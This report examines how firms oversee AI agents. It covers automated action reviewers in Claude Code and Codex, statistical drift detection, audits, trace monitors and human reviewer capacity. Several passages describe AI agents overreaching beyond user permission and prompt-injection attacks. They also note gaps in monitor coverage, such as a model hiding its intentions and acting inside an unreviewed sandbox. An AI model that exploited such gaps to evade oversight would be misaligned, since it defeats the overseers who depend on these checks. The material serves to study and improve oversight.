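Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, reviews actions in two stages. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

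OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes both from what its reviewer sees, leaving the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. But Anthropic's reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

The table includes newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), along with those from the two earlier accounts.

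| Check | Test | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Codex auto-review | Requests from real use at OpenAI | | at most 0.9% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions at Anthropic | | 0.4% |
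| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Attacks designed by Apollo Research | 7% | |

These rates don't show which check is better, because the tests differ. The 0.9% is the share of requests that OpenAI's reviewer refused, and some of those refusals were presumably right. The 17% rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 17% may still be the most informative figure, since the actions came from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

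Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed its attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The rate was 12% before Anthropic improved the check. Anthropic had never had access to some of the final attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude models with Codex. None of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with auto-review, in a version that OpenAI has since updated. But the underlying models account for most of the difference. With the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's model. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while auto-review cut the success rate against Codex by more than two-thirds.

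Neither company has published how much delay its check adds. Trębacz and colleagues list added latency among the things OpenAI monitors but give no figure, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact" on cost and latency. Checking an action with a second model must take far longer than checking it against a rule, and may take about as long as one of the agent's own steps. A trading firm would notice that delay, although a customer waiting for a refund wouldn't.

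A wrong refusal does little to hold up a coding agent, because the agent can usually find another route. At a wrong-refusal rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if the errors were independent. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and Claude Code returns to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. A refund agent often has no other route, so the shop should send refused refunds to a person.

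The shop could use a second model to check each refund against its policy. If a faulty update made one decision in five wrong, the agent would make 60 wrong decisions a day. A check that missed 17% of these would let about ten through, but the shop's limit allows fewer than three. Rates from coding probably won't carry over exactly to refunds, but a check of this quality could greatly reduce the loss and still leave the shop in breach.

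### What these checks miss

A rule check can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down. A second model can help by comparing an action with the user's general purpose, but it still needs information about what matters to the company. By default, Anthropic's reviewer model treats only the current project and the places where that project's code is stored as trusted. A company has to describe its own servers, sensitive data and trusted partners before the reviewer can assess actions that involve them.

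Checks also miss actions that are never sent to them. Codex's reviewer received only 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where its actions would not be reviewed. Claude Code also skips review for read-only actions and edits within the project. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an outside stress test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions and that 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the reviewer.

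Users can reduce coverage further by approving whole groups of commands in advance. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Auto mode suspends such broad permissions but keeps narrow ones by default. A company can send nearly every command to the reviewer instead, but this means more waiting. A check on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent tells people. If the refund agent promises a customer a free kettle in a chat message, there may be no tool call to block.

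An action can also start within its limits and exceed them later. In the robot simulation, this happened when, for example, a person walked into the work area or the arm pressed too hard. Defenses that checked only before the task started detected none of these violations. A monitor that kept checking during the task detected 61%.

A check that keeps a record of the session can stop some harmful sequences of permitted steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of forbidding external messages once an agent has read confidential data. It also proposes tying approval to an action's effect instead of the tool used, so that refunds, credits and anything else that pays a customer would fall under the same limit.

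Whoever writes such a rule has to foresee the dangerous combination. RATION's policies don't yet cover relationships across several tools, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Ideally, a check would examine the agent's whole plan before the first step, but few agent systems make the plan available. Most checks receive one call at a time, and monitors that read a whole session often run only after some actions have taken effect. Even if the shop's check refuses a refund because the agent has just changed the customer's bank details, the stranger's details are already on the account.

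## How many decisions pass before a change in behaviour shows?

To enforce its 1% limit on wrong decisions, the shop has to count errors over many refunds and judge when there are too many to be due to chance. Factories had the same problem a century ago when machines began to produce more defective parts, and the statistical methods they developed also work for software. Suppose for now that the refund agent normally gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and that the shop learns immediately whether each decision was right.

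### Control charts

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart in the 1920s. A firm plots some measure over time, such as the number of errors each day, and marks a limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal average. (The standard deviation measures how far a figure typically is from its average by chance.) Any point beyond the limit is a reason to investigate.

At 300 decisions a day, the shop would normally expect three errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The limit is therefore a little above eight, so nine errors in a day raise an alarm. Chance alone would produce such a day about once in nine months. If the error rate jumped to 5%, errors would average 15 a day, and the chart would have about a 96% chance of raising an alarm after the first full day. But if the rate rose only to 1.5%, the alarm would take about 25 days on average.

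The chart is slow to detect small changes because it compares each day with the limit separately. Five errors a day for two weeks would never raise an alarm, even though the total of 70, where the shop expected 42, is very unlikely to be chance. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this "information loss". They also report that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, which makes it a good tool for large, sudden breaches.

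### How CUSUM works

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that carries evidence over from one decision to the next. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it works like this:

1. Choose the normal error rate, p₀, and the error rate to detect, p₁. In this example they are 1% and 5%.
2. Keep a running score that starts at zero. For each wrong decision, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 1.61 points (ln is the natural logarithm). For each right decision, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is −0.041 points.
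3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, raise an alarm.

One error adds about as much to the score as 39 correct decisions subtract. At the normal error rate, the correct decisions outweigh the errors and the score stays near zero. At a 5% error rate, the score climbs by about four points every 100 decisions. Without the reset, a long good period would leave the score far below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back before a later breach was reported.

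Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The change is invisible in a plot of the data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 measurements later. This was fairly lucky, since the average delay from a score of zero would be nearer 250. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement. A delay of 60 measurements lasts two months if they are taken daily, or one second if they are taken 60 times a second.

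### The shortest possible delay

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Statisticians measure how often false alarms occur by the average run length, γ, which is the mean number of decisions before an alarm when nothing has changed. Even if γ is 100,000, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 decisions.

The delay also depends on how much the change alters the decisions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average number of points each decision contributes after the change:

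D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately:

Delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here the delay is the average number of decisions from the change to the alarm, assuming the least favorable history before the change. For CUSUM, the least favorable history leaves the score at zero when the change occurs.

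The formula divides the height of a threshold by the rate of climb. In *Beyond boundaries*, a review of Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain why ln(γ) is a suitable threshold. CUSUM amounts to a series of tests, one starting at each decision. With that threshold, a test that starts during normal operation has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever raising an alarm, and Lorden showed that the average run to a false alarm is then at least γ decisions. The harder part of the proof was showing that no other method with so few false alarms can detect a change much sooner.

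With γ = 100,000, ln(γ) is 11.5. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, D is about 0.041 and the formula gives a delay of about 280 decisions. That is 1.4 hours at 200 decisions an hour, or 2.8 seconds at 100 a second. In both cases, about 14 of the 280 decisions will be errors. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, D is about 0.0011 and the delay is about 10,500 decisions.

The formula overestimates these delays because it becomes accurate only as γ grows without limit, and 100,000 isn't large enough. A threshold of 11.5 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 decisions between false alarms, but in the 5% example the true average would be nearly 7 million. The shop can lower the threshold to about 7.3 and still average 100,000, which reduces the delay to about 160 decisions. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any γ if the threshold is set so that the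 true average equals γ. The figures in the table's fourth column are therefore the best that any method could achieve with the same data.

| Change in error rate | D | ln(γ)/D | Shortest delay at γ = 100,000 | At 300 a day | At 200 an hour | At 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0.041 | 280 | about 160 | half a day | 48 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 1% to 1.5% | 0.0011 | 10,500 | about 3,300 | 11 days | 16.5 hours | 33 seconds |

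For the smaller change, CUSUM takes 11 days where the shop's control chart took 25, and it also raises slightly fewer false alarms.

D shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so a breach half as large takes up to four times as long to detect. A small breach can therefore do more damage than a large one before it is detected. The jump to 5% causes about six extra errors in 160 decisions, while the drift to 1.5% causes about 17 in 3,300.

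False alarms, by contrast, can be reduced with little added delay. At 100 decisions a second, a γ of 100,000 means a false alarm every 17 minutes, which is too often. If the payment platform wanted only one a month, it would need a γ of about 259 million. The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so it would rise only from about 160 decisions to about 350, or 3.5 seconds.

### What the shop has to know in advance

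To get these delays, the shop must know the error rate before and after the change. It can't know the later rate, so it has to guess. Suppose it tunes CUSUM to detect 5%, and the rate rises only to 1.5%. The score still tends to fall, because it climbs only when more than about 2.5% of decisions are wrong. An alarm would eventually come by chance, after nearly 10,000 decisions instead of 3,300. The shop could run several versions tuned to different rates, or use a version that estimates the new rate from the data. Lorden proved that the estimating version has the same limiting delay, although it needs a somewhat higher threshold and more computation.

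A wrong estimate of the normal rate is just as troublesome. If the shop estimates it from 10,000 past decisions, the estimate could easily be off by 0.2 percentage points. If the shop tunes CUSUM to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, but the normal rate is really 1.2%, it would get a false alarm about every 13,000 decisions instead of every 100,000.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent, apart from the change itself. But one customer with a stack of forged receipts could cause five errors in an afternoon, which is enough to reach a threshold of 7.3. The shop would want to know about the forger, but the agent's general error rate might not have changed. Counting each customer once a day would help, but it would discard some information.

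### When the truth arrives late

The example so far assumes that the shop learns the result of each decision immediately. In practice, this may take weeks, because a customer has to read a bank statement, a supplier has to dispute a payment, or an auditor has to review the file. During a 30-day wait, the small shop makes 9,000 decisions, the retailer makes 144,000, and the platform makes 259 million. The 160 decisions that CUSUM needs then add little to the delay. At an error rate of 5% and $40 per error, the retailer would lose about $320 in 160 decisions but $288,000 in 30 days.

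Some errors are never discovered. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to. A shop that judged its agent by complaints might therefore think the agent had improved when it had become too generous.

Reviewing a random sample straight away is one way to avoid the wait. If the shop reviews 30 of its 300 daily decisions, it has its 160 results in a little over five days. The platform also needs 160 results, but its speed no longer helps, because results arrive only as fast as reviewers can produce them. At 60 reviews an hour, they would need about 2.7 hours, during which the platform would make 960,000 decisions.

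Firms also use proxy signals, which are available immediately and tend to change when the error rate does. Examples for a refund agent are the share of requests it approves, the average refund, and the number of steps it takes per case. Suppose the agent normally approves 70% of requests, and a fault makes it approve an undeserved refund in another 4% of cases. The error rate would rise from 1% to 5%, and the approval rate from 70% to 74%. D is about 0.004 for the change in approval rate, a tenth of its value for the change in error rate, because approvals vary much more by chance than errors do. CUSUM would therefore need about 1,300 decisions instead of 160. The retailer makes that many in 6.4 hours and the platform in 13 seconds, so using the proxy is still much faster than waiting 30 days.

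The approval rate can rise for innocent reasons, such as a faulty batch of kettles that entitles more customers to refunds. It can also stay the same during a breach, if the agent starts approving forged receipts while refusing an equal number of honest customers. An alarm from a proxy like this is a good reason to review a sample of recent decisions immediately, but a poor reason to conclude that the system is in breach. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the system is within its limits.

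### Many groups, many alarms

A change may affect only one kind of case. Suppose the retailer sells 20 categories of goods in equal numbers, and the agent's error rate jumps to 5% for kettles alone. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, and a monitor on the total would need about 11,000 decisions, or 56 hours, to detect that. A separate monitor for kettles would still need 160 decisions, which would take 16 hours at ten kettle decisions an hour. That is much less than 56 hours, but much more than the 48 minutes for a fault that affects every category.

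Splitting the decisions this way doesn't increase false alarms per decision, provided each decision belongs to only one group. But firms usually want to look at the same decisions by product, country, payment method and customer type, and to track several proxies for each. Every additional monitor adds false alarms. A business with 250 daily charts like the shop's, each giving a false alarm about once in nine months, would have to investigate nearly one false alarm a day.

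The business could bring the total back to one false alarm in nine months by making each monitor's false alarms 250 times rarer. With CUSUM, that adds ln(250)/D to the delay, or about 130 decisions when the change is from 1% to 5%. A large group would get through those decisions quickly, but a group with only two decisions a day would need more than two extra months, so it makes sense to merge the smallest groups or check them by hand.

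### How many clean cases does an audit need?

Monitoring detects a change from normal, while an audit can check whether the error rate is below the limit. The shop reviews a random sample of decisions and, if it finds no errors, wants to know how high the error rate could still be.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if all n decisions are correct, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor needs about 3,000 correct decisions with no errors to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, and about 300 to rule out 1%.

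Each error in the sample raises the number of cases the auditor needs. To rule out an error rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 4,700 cases if the sample contains one error and about 6,300 if it contains two. A system comfortably within its limit can therefore fail a small audit. If the shop's agent gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, half the permitted rate, a sample of 300 has only about a 22% chance of containing no errors.

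At 30 reviews a day, the shop would need ten days of clean results to show that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, and 100 days to show that fewer than 0.1% are. The result would be an average over the whole period, during which the agent may have changed. It also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss a fifth of errors, 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 0.125%.

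The required sample hardly depends on the total number of decisions. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day needs the same 3,000 cases as a firm that makes 50,000 a year, so it can sample a much smaller share of its decisions. But an error rate of 0.1% at 100 decisions a second still means 8,640 errors a day, so the platform may need a much stricter limit and a correspondingly larger sample.

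### A monitor for agent runs

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and a monitor could look for trouble in the pattern of those steps before anybody knows the outcome. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on recorded agent runs in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Their main monitoring example uses 2,000 runs by SWE-agent, a coding agent that tries to fix reported software faults. They used 80% of the runs to build the monitor and the rest to test it. SWE-agent failed in 84.3% of runs.

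The method reduces each step to a label, such as "search", "edit" or "submit", and records which labels follow which. This produces a map of the agent's usual behavior with only 25 states. As a new run proceeds, the monitor follows it on the map and calculates a cycle rate, which reflects how much the agent is looping through the same states. It raises an alarm when this rate exceeds a threshold. Following a whole run takes a few millionths of a second and needs no AI model.

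The table gives the results for four thresholds. The share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly flagged follows from the other rates.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 71% | 39% of the way through |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% | 47% |
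| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | none | 59% |

Cho and colleagues suggest using the strictest threshold for automatic interventions, such as restarting the agent, and the loosest for alerting a person. The strictest threshold raised no false alarms, but the test set contained only about 63 successful runs. By the rule of three, the true rate of false alarms could be nearly 5% of successful runs. The threshold also missed almost nine in ten failures, partly because agents fail in different ways. In 44% of SWE-agent's failures, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits, with an average cycle rate of 0.924. In the rest it gave up early, with an average of 0.755. The strictest threshold, 0.957, catches only extreme cases of looping.

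The loosest threshold is only slightly better than flagging every run. Flagging every run would be right 84.3% of the time, and the monitor was right 86.4% of the time, a relative improvement of about 2.5%. A version with a second rule, based on how many different states the agent had visited, caught 95.5% of failures about a third of the way through the run, but its alarms were right only 1.02 times as often as the base rate. Its F1, a common score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored.

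The two-rule monitor did best on simulated airline customer service, where its alarms were right 1.27 times as often as if it had picked runs at random. It did worst on simulated retail customer service, the test most similar to a refund agent's work. There it caught 60% of failures, but only 31% of its alarms were right, slightly fewer than with random picks.

These figures would look far worse in a system that seldom fails. Suppose the small shop had a monitor with the same rates as the loosest threshold for SWE-agent, and three of its 300 daily refunds were wrong. The monitor would flag about 215 refunds to catch two or three wrong ones. With the rates for the 0.917 threshold, it would flag about 29 and catch one. Either list would be a better place to look for wrong refunds than a random sample, but only the shorter one would be much use.

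These recordings contain more information than the cycle rate captures. Cho and colleagues also trained a classifier on many features of each run, including how surprising its sequence of steps was. They measured how often it gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing would achieve 50%. For SWE-agent, the figure was about 80% after the whole run, but only 66% near the point where the two-rule monitor raised its alarms. On ATBench, a test set of safe and unsafe agent runs, it was 89%, but this also relied on the complete run. The ATBench result is more relevant to approved limits because failing at a task is different from breaching a limit.

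A monitor can also become less accurate when the firm changes the model behind its agent. In the customer-service tests, four models attempted the same tasks. A classifier trained and tested on runs by the same model ranked a failing run above a successful one 88% of the time on average. When Cho and colleagues applied it to another model's runs, the average fell to 79%, and the figure for the worst pairing of models was 54%, barely better than guessing. A firm that switches models therefore needs new recordings with known outcomes before it can rely on the old monitor, and those outcomes may take weeks to arrive.

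## How much can human reviewers check?

Blocking checks, statistical monitors and audits all send some cases to people, so a firm needs to know how many cases its reviewers can get through and how many of the wrong decisions they will notice.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and escalates 1% of them. If each of those 100 cases takes four minutes to review, the hourly total is 400 minutes, which is work for 6.7 people. Seven reviewers could handle the average load, but they would be busy 95% of the time. Cases don't arrive at regular intervals, so a queue forms when several arrive together, and a team with so little slack takes a long time to clear it.

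The standard way to estimate the wait is a model called the M/M/c queue. It assumes that cases arrive independently at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that c reviewers take cases in order of arrival. If λ cases arrive per hour and one reviewer can finish μ cases per hour:

Mean wait = C ÷ (cμ − λ)

C is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out its value for telephone exchanges in 1917. With a = λ/μ, which is 6.7 here:

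C = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The term cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity. Seven reviewers can finish 105 cases an hour, five more than arrive. An eighth raises the spare capacity to 20 cases an hour, so the wait drops sharply.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance a new case has to wait | Mean wait | Decisions the system makes during the wait |
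|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 86% | 10.3 minutes | about 1,700 |
| 8 | 83% | 53% | 1.6 minutes | about 270 |
| 9 | 74% | 31% | 32 seconds | about 90 |
| 10 | 67% | 17% | 13 seconds | about 35 |

If the system holds each escalated decision until someone has looked at it, a ten-minute wait only annoys a customer. But if the case is the first sign of a fault that also affects decisions the system doesn't escalate, the wait adds to the detection delay. The system makes another 1,700 decisions before anyone opens the file, and nearly 700 more during the review.

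Suppose escalations double to 200 an hour. Eight reviewers can finish 120, so the backlog grows by 80 cases an hour. After one hour, a new case has to wait about 40 minutes. If escalations then return to 100 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 20 cases an hour and takes four hours to clear, whereas with seven reviewers it would take 19 hours.

A backlog can also build up without a surge. If reviews take five minutes instead of four, eight people can finish only 96 cases an hour, and the backlog grows without limit. The team is then under pressure to review faster, and if it does, the queue will look normal even though the reviews are rushed.

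### Why reviewers miss things

In their oversight framework, Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes when the evidence seems strong enough. Performance depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how much evidence they require before intervening.

For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of wrong refunds and also object to 10% of correct ones. If the same person becomes more reluctant to object, they might catch only 50% of wrong refunds and object to fewer than 2% of correct ones. Their ability to judge a refund hasn't changed, so more training may not help. The firm would do better to look at what happens to people who object. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one way firms undermine oversight.

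Cues also have to be available and noticeable, and reviewers have to interpret them correctly. A reviewer can't spot a forged receipt if the screen shows only the amount and the customer's name.

Psychologists have studied several ways attention fails. Vigilance declines when people watch for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the pointer, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and stop looking for evidence against it. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer the same sort of request so many times that they start approving without reading.

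### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, having earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. It is more telling that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

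To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

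Anthropic's automated check refused 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943, a very small gain for interrupting a programmer dozens of times a day.

These numbers have several limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic used the study to justify making the automated check its default. Some of the decline during a session may also have occurred because people who approve without reading work faster and so were more likely to reach 50 requests. But even if developers on real projects did three times as well, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

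Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do different work, though it does cover people working on their own code.

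### Judging finished work

Judging an agent's finished work takes longer than answering a permission request, which takes seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this slower task by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the tests but violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

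Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find the cases that need a second look. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

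Time was a better guide, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the figures don't show that a slower review would have found the other defects. Still, they suggest that results will eventually get worse if a firm keeps cutting review time.

A firm could give reviewers that time by escalating fewer cases. If the system in the queue example escalated 50 cases an hour instead of 100, the same eight reviewers could spend eight minutes on each, and the mean wait would be only 3.2 minutes. The risk is that the system makes wrong decisions in some of the 50 cases it no longer escalates.

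Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from just six people. Over the whole study, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. If failures make people more alert, the effect seems to fade very quickly.

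The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the study. They then saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and fixed 18 of 35 in the second half, though practice could account for part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so the feedback didn't make them better at knowing when they had missed something.

### Oversight saturation

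*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more activity than people can properly review. Reviewers may still be approving cases, but they come to trust the system too readily, tire of making decisions, and eventually disengage. Over time they can also lose the skill to judge the work. Saturation may set in long before anything visibly goes wrong.

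Escalating more actions can make a system less safe if reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer checking 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The reviewer was perfect for the first 25 cases, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only the riskiest 64% of actions.

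This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody measured how quickly real people decline. Each of the eight reviewers in the queue example would handle about 100 cases in an eight-hour shift. If a real reviewer's limit is close to 25, most of those reviews would be of little use.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the firm should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also list figures a firm can track to see whether saturation has begun, though most of these can change for other reasons.

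| Sign | Under saturation | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Age of cases in the queue | Keeps rising | A short surge |
| Review time per case | Falls, perhaps to a few seconds | Easier cases or more practiced reviewers |
| Override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers reverse | Falls toward zero | A better system |
| Share of planted errors caught | Falls | Harder planted errors |

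Queue age can be misleading on its own, because a team that approves everything unread has no queue. Click counts can be just as misleading. In the programming study, participants who fixed the silent defect in a task spent 62% of that task not typing, compared with 43% when the defect went unfixed, probably because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect.

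*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire. If reviewers reverse 6% of decisions in the first hour of a shift and 2% in the last, and the cases are similar, the drop is more likely due to fatigue than to improvement in the system. This comparison is easy to make, since most firms already record who approved what and when.

Planting errors is the most direct test of reviewers, because the firm knows the right answers. Adding 50 planted errors to the 4,000 cases a team reviews each week increases its work by just over 1%. If the reviewers catch 40, the firm can say with 95% confidence that their true detection rate is roughly between 69% and 91%. The firm would notice a fall to 50% within a week or two, but it could take months to establish a fall to 75%. Fifty cases split among eight reviewers are also far too few to judge each one.

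The firm has to make sure planted errors resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how many errors reviewers miss because of the pace of work.

### When every case arrives at once

The queue model assumes that cases arrive independently, but a single event can produce many at once, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis on December 20, 2025. A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections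 that day, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

In a more detailed account to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble for several hours after the first lights failed around noon. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM.

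Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says it can't tell whether a car really needed help unless an expert looks at each stop.

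The consequences reached people who had nothing to do with Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing, describes an emergency dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. (Both also describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.)

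Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio can work on an ordinary day, when one car has trouble at a confusing intersection while the rest drive on. It fails when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once, and hiring enough workers for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the year.

Waiting for confirmation was the cautious choice for each car, but many waiting cars can block a city's streets and one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law center, pointed to images of robotaxis obstructing each other and warned that remote assistance may work poorly if it treats each vehicle as independent. A remote worker who answers requests in order might release a car that is still blocked by another car whose request comes later.

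Waymo introduced the confirmation requests in its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. The company then grew, but it did not revise the rule until it failed in a larger outage. Firms that add an approval step during a small trial could easily make the same mistake, because the number of requests grows with the system.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also notify its cars that a whole region is blacked out, which reduces their need to send requests. One person's decision about a region can then replace hundreds of decisions about intersections. The idea seems sound, but testing it would take another large outage.

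### Can people supervise without checking every decision?

Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all of this and reply that reviewers don't need to check every decision, because they can set the limits, check samples, handle exceptions and leave the rest to software. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this approach than for others.

One auditor can review a sample of 300 cases in a 40-hour week, at eight minutes each, even if the system makes over a million decisions that week. If all 300 are clean, the auditor can rule out an error rate of 1%. But if auditors noticed only 40% of errors, about as many as the programmers did, the same result would show only that the error rate is below 2.5%. The firm should therefore use the time that a small sample leaves to check each case carefully.

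Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft likewise argued to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to reviewers. This reduces reviewers' workload but makes them depend on whatever selects the cases. If the selection picks out 80% of harmful decisions and reviewers recognize 40% of those, together they stop only 32%. The other 68% go through, and most firms would have no record that anything was wrong with them.

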